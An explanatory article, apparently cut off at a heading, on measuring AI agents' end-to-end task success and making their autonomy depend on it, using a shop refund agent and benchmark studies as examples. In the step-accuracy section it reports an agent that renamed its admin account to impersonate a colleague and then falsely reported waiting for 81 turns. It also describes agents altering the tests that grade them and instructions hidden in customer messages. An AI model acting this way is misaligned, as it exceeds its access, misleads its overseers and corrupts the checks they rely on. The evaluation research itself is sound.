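# Measuring end-to-end task success of AI agents and making their autonomy depend on it

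## What are autonomy and end-to-end task success?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions, with software tools, to reach a goal. Businesses run agents that answer customers, write and test code and reset employees' passwords, and some of these agents finish a job before any person has looked at it. An agent's autonomy is how much it may do without a person's involvement. Its end-to-end task success is whether the whole task reached the intended result within the rules that governed it. One proposal for governing agents makes autonomy depend on task success by letting an agent act without a person's prior approval only on tasks where someone has measured its success and found it high enough.

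An online shop's refund agent illustrates all these terms. A customer writes in the shop's chat window that a $40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. She is keeping a $25 set of mugs from the same order. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, to the card used for the order, once the customer has proved who she is and confirmed the amount.

### The agent and the run

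Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the word "agent" has no standard definition. They compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. The refund agent meets both definitions.

The refund agent has four main parts. The model is a large language model that reads the conversation so far and produces the next message or request to use a tool. The instructions, which the shop writes, describe the model's job and contain the refund policy. The tools are functions that the model can call. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* sorts them into data tools, which look things up; action tools, which change something; and other agents that a larger agent can call. The refund agent needs a data tool to find the order and an action tool to pay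 the money. The surrounding software, or harness, passes messages to the model, runs the tools it requests and returns the results. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, also lists memory, access controls, human approvals and activity logs as components of an agent.

The software can enforce some of the shop's rules, but others can only be written in the instructions. For example, if the payment tool rejects any card that wasn't used to pay for the order, the model cannot break that rule, however badly it reasons. But the tool cannot check whether the customer agreed to the amount. The same model can therefore do well in one shop's system and poorly in another's. This is why, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together.

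A run is one attempt by the agent at one task, from the customer's first message to the point where the agent stops. Anthropic calls this a "trial". The model's output varies from run to run, so the agent can succeed at a request in one run and fail at the same request in another. Each run leaves a transcript, which records every message and tool call, and an outcome, which is the state of the shop's systems at the end. The transcript may not match the outcome. If the agent ends by writing "Your refund is on its way" but the payment system shows no refund, the outcome is that the customer has not been refunded.

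### Success on the refund task

A run of the kettle task succeeds end to end if the right customer gets $40 back on the right card, the order and account records show it, and the agent breaks no rules. A refund of $65 fails because it includes the mugs. A refund of $40 to someone who guessed the order number also fails.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) formalises this idea. It describes a task by an outcome condition *G*, a set of invariants *I* that must hold wherever they apply, a set of authorised actions *A* and a budget of resources *B*. A run completes the task if *G* is true of the final state. Policy-compliant completion also requires every action to belong to *A* and every invariant in *I* to hold. End-to-end success means policy-compliant completion. For the kettle, *G* is the $40 credit and the updated records, one invariant is that the shop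 never refunds more than the customer paid, and *A* excludes actions such as changing the customer's delivery address. The paper has a separate category, safe termination, for runs in which the agent does not complete the task but properly abstains or hands it to a person, without doing damage.

An agent can succeed by refusing the customer's request. If the kettle had arrived 90 days ago, the correct result under the policy would be a refusal and an unchanged account.

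Scoring customer service in this all-or-nothing way goes back at least to *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). They simulated a shop and an airline, had a language model play the customer, and wrote each customer's instructions so that only one final database state could be right. The agent scored 1 if the database ended in exactly that state and its replies contained the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could break the policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm and still score 1.

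The score should include the agent's replies. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 linked jobs in simulated business software. On the longest chains, excluding tasks that no model passed, 77% of the failed runs left the systems in the correct state and failed only on the answer they returned. Nearly all of those failures came from two of the simulated environments, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere. For the shop, the equivalent failure is a correct refund of $40 with a message that promises $65.

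Step accuracy, by contrast, is the share of individual steps (a lookup, a calculation, a tool call) that were correct. IMDA advises organisations to test both, and lists overall task execution, compliance with policy and correct use of tools as separate checks. A run described by Wang and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then download it and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Most of its 98 actions were individually harmless, but it downloaded nothing and left the account under its new name.

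### From single steps to the whole task

Suppose that a refund takes 30 steps and that each step comes out right 99% of the time, whatever happened before it. The chance that all 30 come out right is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

so about one refund in four contains an error, although the step accuracy looks excellent. At 69 steps the figure drops below one half. For 99% of 30-step refunds to be free of errors, each step would have to be right about 99.97% of the time.

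The phrase "whatever happened before it" amounts to assuming that errors are independent. Without that assumption, the same step accuracy can produce very different rates of end-to-end success. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs of 30 steps each, and any wrong step makes its run fail. If 300 of the 30,000 steps are wrong, step accuracy is 99%. If those 300 errors fall in 300 different runs, 70% of the runs succeed. If they all fall in ten runs where every step is wrong, 99% succeed.

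In practice, errors tend to follow other errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software engineering agents got a step wrong 40.4% of the time just after a wrong step, against 3.0% just after a correct one. For agents operating a computer through its screen, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Wan and colleagues also tested the jobs in their chains one at a time, which let them compare the formula directly with results. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single jobs. If success on each job were independent, it would pass about 35% of the time on a chain of 20, but it passed 72.7%. Part of that difference comes from the grading, since a chain's grader checked only the last job and the earlier ones on which the result depended. The rest plausibly arises because a model that copes with the early jobs in a given environment tends to cope with the later ones.

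Repairing errors affects task success as much as clustering does. An agent that opens the wrong order can see that there is no kettle in it, search again and still issue the correct refund. If the refund agent repaired half of its errors before they did harm, its 74% success rate would rise to about 86%. Wang and colleagues give a longer example with invented parameters, in which an agent has a 3% chance per step of introducing an error and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of causing irreversible failure. About 10% of runs get through 100 steps without such a failure if the agent never repairs errors, and about 60% do if it has a 25% chance per step of repairing an error.

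There is evidence that agents fix their own errors in practice. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), between 39% and 44% of successful runs by agents working at a command line had hit an error and then fixed it. But repair seems to depend on a signal that something is wrong, which an agent gets when a lookup returns no kettle but may not get when a $65 refund goes through smoothly. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error, but lost track of details when no error message prompted them. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, 69.5% of the runs with a first mistake never recovered to solve the task.

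*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful null model, not an established law. The 74% is therefore best read as a warning that reliable individual steps do not guarantee a reliable refund process. To learn how often the refund agent succeeds, the shop has to count how many whole runs succeed.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. This is separate from how well the agent works, and the paper calls it "a deliberate design decision". The paper describes five versions of an agent with the same model, tools and environment, which differ only in the user's role. The user is whoever gives the agent its task. In the table below, that is an employee on the shop's support desk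 who passes the customer's request to the agent.

| Level | Role of the user | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The employee runs the case. The agent finds the order or drafts a reply when asked. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the work. The agent checks the delivery record while the employee talks to the customer, and the employee can take over the agent's part at any time. |
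| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and runs the case, and asks for the employee's judgement, for instance on whether a photo shows damage in transit. The employee can pause it or request changes. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent runs the case and stops only when it is stuck or reaches an action that needs a sign-off, such as a refund above $100. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent issues every refund itself. The employee can read the activity log and has an emergency off-switch, but no other control. |

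A very capable agent can operate at autonomy level 1, and a limited one can operate at level 5 if its task is simple enough. Autonomy also differs from the range of things an agent can do, which IMDA calls its action-space. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day with nobody watching, yet it can do very little. A refund agent that must ask before each payment has less autonomy but a larger action-space, because it can pay out money.

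*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agent products on the market, used level 2 of this scale as its reference point for which systems to include. IMDA's guidance contains a four-step version of the scale.

Prior approval means that a person must accept an action before it takes effect. On this scale, an agent can stop needing approval for a given action without moving to level 5. At level 4, a list determines which actions need approval. If the list includes every refund, the employee must still approve the $40 refund for the kettle. If it includes only refunds above $100, the agent pays the $40 on its own, and the employee remains available for harder cases.

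### The success-based condition

The success-based condition is the following rule:

> An AI agent may act without prior approval on a class of tasks only if (1) its end-to-end success on that class is measurable, and (2) the measurements show that its success is high enough.

Part (1) concerns the task and the means of checking it. Small refunds plausibly meet part (1), because the shop can compare each refund with the order, the payment record and the policy. Suppose the shop also wanted the agent to offer vouchers to unhappy customers to keep them loyal for years. The shop might be unable to tell whether the voucher in any one conversation had worked, in which case this class of tasks would fail part (1) however capable the agent was.

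Part (2) concerns the agent's results. If the shop can measure refunds well and finds that 74% succeed when it required 99%, the class passes part (1) but fails part (2). The rule doesn't specify a success rate, so someone has to decide what is high enough for each class. A good agent that nobody has tested also fails part (2).

The words "only if" make the condition necessary but not sufficient, so a shop whose agent meets both parts may still keep a person in charge for other reasons. An agent that fails either part may still do the work if a person approves its actions before they take effect.

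A task class is the set of tasks, tools and operating conditions that both the measurement and the permission cover. For the shop, it might be refunds of up to $100, to the original card, on orders delivered within the last 30 days, for customers who write in English in the chat window. A refund for a $600 laptop falls outside this class, as does a request made by telephone. Some companies already set autonomy by class. IMDA reports that Dayos, an automation company, lets its IT support agent handle password resets and similar requests, about 60% of tickets, without an engineer. An engineer must approve the agent's fixes on another 30%, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos sorted its tickets by how severe and reversible a mistake would be and how feasible human review was, rather than by the agent's measured success.

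The permission also covers only the version of the agent that the shop tested, which includes the model and the particular instructions, tools and software around it. It doesn't allow GPT-5.5 to issue refunds in every setup. When the shop switches to a newer model, rewrites the refund policy or adds a tool for store credit, the old results are for a system it no longer runs. Similarly, Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that can be invalidated by a change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment.

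## Why tie permission to measured success?

The closest published idea to the success-based condition is contract-first decomposition, a principle for delegating work to AI agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that someone may delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify its outcome, and calls this a "binding constraint". If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the person or agent delegating it has to keep splitting it into smaller tasks until each one has a workable check.

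The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, imagine a future economy in which millions of agents hire one another. Payment, reputation and blame would all depend on whether an agent did what it agreed to do, so someone must be able to check. A shop with one refund agent also needs to check that agent's work, though on a smaller scale.

### Contract-first decomposition, step by step

1. The delegator specifies the result, along with the agent's role, its resource limits and how often it must report. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) offers a similar contract for agents inside companies. It has five parts: the conditions for starting, the request, the acceptable outcomes, the procedure that grades a run, and the limits the agent must respect. The contract lists acceptable outcomes, not a fixed sequence of tool calls, so the agent can choose its own route.
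2. The delegator fixes the check before any work starts. Tomašev and colleagues describe four kinds. The delegator can inspect the result, pay a third party to audit it, demand a cryptographic proof that a particular program ran correctly, or have several agents judge the result and reward those who side with the majority.
3. The delegator splits any part that has no adequate check, and repeats this until the pieces match the checks available.
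4. The delegator assigns each piece under a contract that pairs every requirement with its check and a penalty for failure. An agent that cannot supply the required evidence, such as a signed log of software tests, must decline the job.
5. The delegator runs the check. If the work passes, the delegator releases the payment and issues a signed record that counts towards the agent's reputation. An agent that passed some of the work to another agent must verify that portion itself and remains liable for it.

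This procedure corresponds mainly to part (1) of the success-based condition, that success is measurable. It checks one result at a time, whereas part (2) concerns a record over many runs. The DeepMind framework uses reputation as that record. Agents with a poor reputation face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while those with a good one work with little intervention. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy jobs. Keeping a separate record for each task class prevents this, because an agent would not earn permission to refund laptops by correctly issuing a thousand $10 refunds.

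The constraint is also less strict than its name suggests. The same paper elsewhere allows hard-to-verify tasks to go to highly trusted agents or to proceed under labour-intensive oversight. It lets short, predictable, low-stakes tasks skip the procedure, since the checks could take more resources than the work is worth.

### A market report

Suppose the online shop is deciding whether to sell coffee grinders and wants an agent to write a market report. No test exists for "a good market report", so the shop splits the task.

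| Piece of the report | Possible check | Does the check settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of 40 grinders at five named retailers | A program reopens each page and compares the price | Yes, if it runs the same day |
| Sales figures, each with a source | Someone confirms that the figure appears in the source | Yes for the copying, no for whether the source is right |
| Market size and growth, calculated from those figures | A spreadsheet repeats the calculation | Yes |
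| Main complaints in 2,000 customer reviews | Two employees sort a sample and compare their results with the agent's | Partly, since the employees will sometimes disagree |
| Forecast of next year's demand | The shop waits a year | Not in time for this decision |
| Recommendation to stock grinders or not | None that everyone would accept | No |

The agent could reasonably do the first three jobs unattended. An employee would review the complaints and the forecast and make the recommendation. Tomašev and colleagues expect delegators to divide work this way, reserving some pieces for people.

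Splitting the task also creates gaps that none of these checks cover. Every price in the report could be right while the report omits a retailer that sells half the country's grinders. The shop could list the retailers the agent must cover, but then the shop would be doing some of the research itself. *Dittany* (2026) notes that in systems with several agents, each agent may finish its assigned work while part of the user's request remains unresolved.

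The pieces may also contradict one another. One agent might give brand A a 70% chance of leading the market next year while another gives brand B 50%. Each estimate is coherent alone, but only one brand can lead, and the chances add up to 120%. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) checked 1,876 groups of linked claims from four mid-tier language models and found some inconsistency, whether small or large, in 33% to 94% of them. Having another model combine the claims did not solve the problem. A mathematical correction did, but someone had to state how the claims were linked.

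Even a perfect check can approve the wrong result if the specification is wrong. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm with near certainty that a proof establishes a formal statement. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a system in which agents translate written proofs into checkable form, still uses a separate reviewing agent to guard against "a valid but wrong theorem", meaning a correct proof of a statement the mathematician did not intend. The shop would make the same mistake if it asked for list prices when every retailer sells grinders at a discount.

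### The missing human backstop

An agent that works alone needs a better record than one whose work a person reviews. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compare a coding assistant with a customer-service agent that works unattended. A programmer reads the coding assistant's suggestions before accepting them, so a bad one usually wastes only some time. The researchers think this review is how coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes. Nobody checks the customer-service agent's work, so its mistakes reach the customer. They conclude that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

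The value of the backstop depends on how many failures the reviewer catches. Let *p* be the agent's success rate and *c* the share of its failures that the reviewer stops. To let through no more failures than the reviewed agent does, an unattended agent needs a success rate of

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

If the agent succeeds 90% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of its failures, the agent must succeed 98% of the time to match that result unattended. If the reviewer approves everything out of habit, *c* (the share of failures caught) is zero, and a 90% success rate is enough to match the existing arrangement, which is a poor one.

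Rabanser and colleagues emphasise the word "unpredictably". Two agents can have the same success rate while one always fails on the same identifiable tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. The shop could use the first agent safely by narrowing its task class. For instance, if every failed refund involved an order paid for with two cards, the shop could send those orders to an employee. It could not do this with the second agent. The Princeton group therefore wants organisations to set minimum scores for consistency and safety, as well as considering average success, before moving an agent from a pilot into full use.

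### Setting the threshold before choosing an agent

A threshold offers little protection if the shop picks it after seeing the results. A manager who has already paid for a refund agent may discover that 93% was good enough all along. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with deciding what a system must do, has a proposal that addresses this. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, want teams to complete an "Agency Justification Record" before they commit to building an agent. The record has six criteria, most of which the task should meet:

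- the steps cannot be fixed in advance;
- the work requires interpreting unstructured material, such as letters or notes;
- the work involves acting on several systems;
- there are success criteria or intermediate checks that reveal a run going wrong before it does harm;
- limits such as approvals, sandboxes or reversible actions can contain the harm;
- the team has stated how much better than the existing process the agent must be, and how it will find out.

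Their main example is a group of agents that coordinates patients' discharge from hospital. To justify its use, the group must cut discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20%, measured over 90 patient episodes. They argue that without such a commitment, no result could show that choosing an agent was a mistake.

Some conditions rule out an agent however many of the criteria a task meets, and one of them is that nobody can verify the outcomes. This is stricter than the success-based condition, which would still let an agent do such work with a person approving its actions. Being able to measure outcomes well is not enough to justify using an agent, though. Arora and colleagues reject an agent for code review, even though its comments are easy to assess and its actions are reversible, because the steps are predictable and a simpler system would do nearly as well. They developed the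 record with two experienced practitioners and have not yet tried it on real projects, so there is no evidence that teams who use it make better choices.

### The argument and its weak points

Together, these proposals support a single argument, though none of them sets it out in full:

1. A person who approves an agent's actions in advance stops some failures from taking effect.
2. Removing that approval is acceptable only if the extra failures would be rare or mild enough.
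3. The only way to learn whether they would be is to measure end-to-end success on the task class.
4. Until someone has learned this, the approval should stay.

The success-based condition follows if all four premises are true.

How reliably approval stops failures varies between workplaces. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many approval requests may start granting them without real scrutiny. A shop that wants to know what it would lose by removing approval therefore has to measure its reviewers as well as its agent, for example by adding some deliberately wrong refunds to the queue.

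**The extra failures must be rare or mild.** A success rate measures how often an agent fails, but not how much harm each failure does. An agent that fails 5% of the time by sending a duplicate apology does less harm than one that fails 0.5% of the time by paying a stranger. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Requiring approval has drawbacks too, as when a patient who is ready to go home waits for a signature. The required success rate should therefore depend on the harm from a typical failure, the harm from the worst one and the drawbacks of keeping a person involved.

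**Task success has to be measured end to end.** Testing each part of a system does not show that the whole will work. High accuracy on individual steps, for example, does not guarantee a correct refund. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, finds a similar gap between performance on sub-skills and on whole tasks. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws the same lesson from safety engineering, where accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification.

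*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) shows how this happens in an experiment with a simulated warehouse robot. The robot had to reach a dock while staying at least 40 cm from a worker who crossed its path. The researchers kept every part of its software the same except the controller, which sets its speed and direction. They first tested 384 controllers with idealised versions of the other parts, in which every sensor reading was exact and current. Of the 112 controllers that passed, 88 broke the robot's overall requirements when the other parts performed at the limits of their specifications. The researchers then used a stricter test that allowed for those limits and included everything the other parts needed from the controller. Only 12 controllers passed, and all were safe.

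One of those needs was that the robot turn slowly before stopping, because its positioning software was accurate only after a slow turn. A controller that turned too fast passed every scenario in the idealised test. In the full simulation, it stopped 26 cm from the dock in all nine runs, and the system reported success each time.

If every part passes its test, that can show that the whole system succeeds, but only if each part's specification includes what its neighbours need from it. Damera and colleagues prove this mathematically for systems whose parts have formal specifications. However, the stricter test rejected at least 12 safe controllers. It also requires a precise description of every neighbouring part, and a shop is unlikely to have one for its customers or for a language model.

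The experiment also shows that end-to-end measurement can miss a danger. One of the 88 unsafe controllers kept the worker safe in all 30 ordinary runs of the complete system. When the researchers searched for difficult conditions within the system's specified limits, it came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs. The stricter test of the controller alone had already exposed this danger, so the word "only" in the third premise is too strong. Whole-task results are necessary where nobody can specify the parts completely, but analyzing the parts can show where to look for failures.

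A broader objection is that people manage plenty of things without measuring them. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (2026), report on a workshop at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which started from the premise "We cannot govern what we cannot measure." The statistician W. Edwards Deming, in *The New Economics*, called a very similar idea about management "a costly myth". (John Hunter points out in *Myth* that people often credit Deming with the opposite view by quoting only the middle of his sentence, without the words "It is wrong to suppose that" before it.) The management scholar Henry Mintzberg, in *If You Can't Measure It, You'd Better Manage It* (2015), gives the examples of a company's culture and the market for a novel product, which managers have to deal with even though nobody has a good measure of either.

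Deming and Mintzberg are right about the general claim. A shop can govern an agent it cannot measure by restricting its tools, capping its spending or having an employee approve its work. But in their examples managers keep using their judgement, while the success-based condition concerns what happens when nobody judges each action any more. Without measurement, the shop has little basis for removing the employee's approval, and this narrower claim is enough to support the rule without the Brookings premise.

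**Until then, the approval should stay.** A refund agent that nobody has tested might be right 99.9% of the time, so a lack of measurement doesn't show that an agent is dangerous, only that we don't know how reliable it is. The fourth premise is therefore a choice about who bears the burden of proof, and it places that burden on whoever wants to remove the human approver.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defends a similar approach by comparing an agent to a new employee, who starts with supervised or reversible work and receives more responsibility after showing sound judgement. The comparison works well for refunds. While employees approve the agent's refunds, the shop can record how many were correct and use that record to decide whether to end supervision. For work like the loyalty vouchers, the shop may never learn whether a decision was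 right, so it could lack the evidence to ever lift the restriction.

The shop may already let employees hand out vouchers on their own without measuring the effect, which raises the question of why it should treat an agent differently. One reason is that an agent may repeat the same mistake in every conversation in the shop, while an employee's bad habit affects only the customers that employee serves. This reason is strong when mistakes are expensive or hard to undo, but weak for a $2 voucher with a monthly spending cap, where the shop could sensibly accept not knowing the effect.

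### Is measured success enough?

Most of these authors treat measured success as necessary for autonomy but not sufficient. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. They worry that companies will use good scores to justify deploying agents too early. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same research, recommends that organisations require reliability certification before deployment. Tomašev and colleagues would add human approval, where appropriate, in areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent gains autonomy one skill at a time, and each promotion beyond the entry level requires both evidence of competence and a recorded decision by a person. Demotion is automatic when quality falls.

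Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue on security grounds that a good record is not enough to justify giving an agent more authority. Such a record shows that the agent is likely to use its authority well in normal conditions, but not that it would resist an attacker who hides instructions in a customer's message. The agent may also have produced much of the evidence itself, which gives it some control over its own promotion. They therefore propose that the user set a fixed ceiling at the start. The agent's active authority is *P* ∩ *B*, the overlap between the set of effects that the evidence would support (*P*) and the set under the ceiling (*B*). A refund agent with a ceiling of $100 might begin at $25 and rise to $100, but it could go no higher without a new permission from the shop, however good its results.

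*Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, comes closest to treating measured success as enough to grant autonomy. An agent receives a level of autonomy for a class of tasks when its scorecard meets that level's requirements, and loses it automatically if later results fall below them. At the top level, it can merge and deploy code without anyone approving each change. Even then, it works within a policy that people wrote on grounds other than its scorecard, and people review the audit records afterwards.

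## How is success scored, and how often is the score wrong?

Every success rate depends on a grader, the program, person or AI model that decides whether a run succeeded. A grader can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a failed run counted as a success, such as one that refunded $65 for the $40 kettle. A false fail is a good run that the grader rejects, perhaps because the agent wrote "40 dollars" where a program expected "$40.00". False passes are the greater danger for a shop that wants to let the agent issue refunds without approval, because they make the agent look safer than it is. False fails keep employees approving refunds that don't need approval.

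### Valid tasks and valid grades

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two requirements. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task.

Suppose every refund in the shop's test is for $40. An agent that always pays $40 would pass without reading the orders. The grader would score it correctly, since every customer received the right amount, but the tasks would lack validity. The shop would need to write new ones. Now suppose the amounts vary and the grader checks the amount but not the card. A refund to a stranger's card would pass, so the shop would need to improve the grader.

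Zhu and colleagues turned the two requirements into a checklist for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a grader. For task validity, developers should remove anything left over from earlier runs, keep the answers inaccessible to the agent, freeze the test environment and confirm that every task has a solution. They should also investigate odd results, such as agents repeatedly failing easy tasks, which may be impossible, or succeeding only on hard ones, which may have a shortcut. The checks for outcome validity depend on the type of grader. A third part covers reporting, including whether developers disclose known faults.

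The team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting. The table shows some of these flaws, along with one in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark which the team repaired using the checklist.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | Serves customers | Doing nothing is the right final state for 38% of tasks | An agent that returns empty replies scores 38% |
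| WebArena | Uses websites | Loose text matching and an untested AI judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| KernelBench | Writes code for graphics chips | Tests vary too few features of the input | About 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Does freelance programming jobs | The agent can alter the tests that grade it | 100% is possible with no work done |
| CVE-Bench | Attacks vulnerable websites | Signs of an attempted attack count as a successful one | About 33 points too high |
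| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Operates a computer | 13 of 46 tasks broke when websites changed | 28 points too low for one agent |

The OSWorld fault appeared after the benchmark's release, when real websites changed their layouts and URLs. A shop's own test could develop the same fault if it relied on a courier's tracking page that later changed.

### Comparing the final state with a target

The natural way to grade refunds is to have a program compare the shop's records after the run with what they should be. τ-bench, the simulated shop and airline, scores agents this way. The comparison takes little compute, gives the same result every time and doesn't depend on the agent's own report of success.

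Zhu and colleagues list three conditions for reliably checking an agent's final state against a target. The target has to include every final state that a successful agent could reach. If the shop's staff would file a cracked kettle under either "damaged in transit" or "faulty", a program that accepts only one of them will mark some successful runs as failures. The comparison also has to cover records that the agent should have left alone, or an agent could refund the kettle, delete the customer's address and still pass. Finally, the target must be hard to hit by accident.

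τ-bench had trouble with the last condition. In 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct database is an unchanged one. An agent that returned empty replies passed all of these tasks. Its 38% on the airline set beat the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model of the time. Refusing a refund on a kettle that arrived 90 days ago is a real success, but an agent that ignores the customer hasn't refused anything. Running a do-nothing agent through the test is an easy way for the shop to find out how much of a score requires no ability at all.

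The answer key that agents are scored against may be wrong. Cuadron and colleagues (2025), a team at Amazon, found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the 26 tasks that the Amazon team had verified for their reliability study. All agents were significantly more accurate on these tasks than on the full set, which suggests that many of the errors caused false fails.

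The faulty tasks had distorted other measurements too. Predictability, which includes whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, improved for nearly every agent on the clean set. When a bad answer key marks a correct, confident answer wrong, the agent looks overconfident. Safety scores also rose for nearly every agent. Consistency did not reliably improve, plausibly because an agent that fails the same impossible task five times out of five counts as perfectly consistent.

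Checking answer keys by hand is slow. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compared two manual reviews of the airline tasks, one by the Amazon team, with reviews by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each failed run, the models received the transcript, the policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. If the agent had clearly broken the written policy, the failure stood. This procedure examines only runs that the grader failed, so it can find false fails but not false passes. A shop that audited only its failed refunds would raise its score and miss the $65 refund that wrongly passed.

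Published scores can stay wrong after someone finds the error. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes three faults reported on 3 September 2026 to the maintainers of HAL, a leaderboard of agent results run from Princeton. Within five weeks the maintainers had reproduced all three and posted notes on the site, but the archived records remained unchanged. According to one note, some records of what an agent did also contain the reference actions from the answer key, which users must remove before studying the agent's behaviour. Another note describes one group of airline scores as a lower bound that users should not compare directly with another group. A related issue filed with τ-bench had received no reply by 3 November.

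An agent can also reach the correct final state while breaking the policy, as Yao and colleagues acknowledged of τ-bench. Some violations leave no trace in the records, and catching those requires reading the transcript.

### Running software tests

When an agent writes code, the grader usually runs tests on it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). The grader runs one set of tests to check that the problem is fixed and another to check that existing features still work.

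Tests catch only the mistakes their writers anticipated. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without writing a correct patch. They also report that inadequate tests made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

Tests can also require things that the instructions never mention. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) covers a revision of Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks for agents that work at a command line. The revision changed 28 tasks, including 16 in which the instructions didn't match the tests. The Chinese AI company Z.ai had already published a corrected version that fixed such mismatches by adding the test's requirements to the instructions. Terminal-Bench's developers more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because they thought that telling the agent what the test requires gives away part of the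 answer. The shop might reasonably prefer Z.ai's method if its accounting software needs refunds recorded in a particular format, since the agent will also have those instructions in real use.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied whether the people who maintain software projects would accept patches that pass the tests. It had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems and say whether they would merge each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They were not told who or what had written each patch.

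Depending on the model, the maintainers' acceptance rate was a third to a half of the test pass rate. But the maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which a maintainer had previously approved. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. This reduced the average gap between the models' test pass rates and acceptance rates from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points. On the adjusted figures, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

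Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Whether those working patches count as false passes depends on the project's requirements. Ugly code that works is a success in a script that someone will run once and delete, but it may not be in a library that volunteers will maintain for another decade.

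METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and that better prompting might fix many of the complaints. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use, and newer models may do better. The lack of feedback matters less for the success-based condition, though, because an agent that merges its own code doesn't get a maintainer's comments either.

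An earlier METR comparison covered 18 tasks and a single model, with METR's own staff as reviewers. Its tasks were much harder, with human solutions changing more than 500 lines of code on average, versus about 17 in the newer study. METR therefore warns against comparing the two studies' results directly.

These findings are compatible with an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that only 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks were incorrect, ambiguous or impossible. A task can be clear and solvable while its tests let poor patches through, so a benchmark may do well on task validity and badly on outcome validity. Most of the grading errors in METR's sample were false passes. When the maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems.

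### People and AI models as graders

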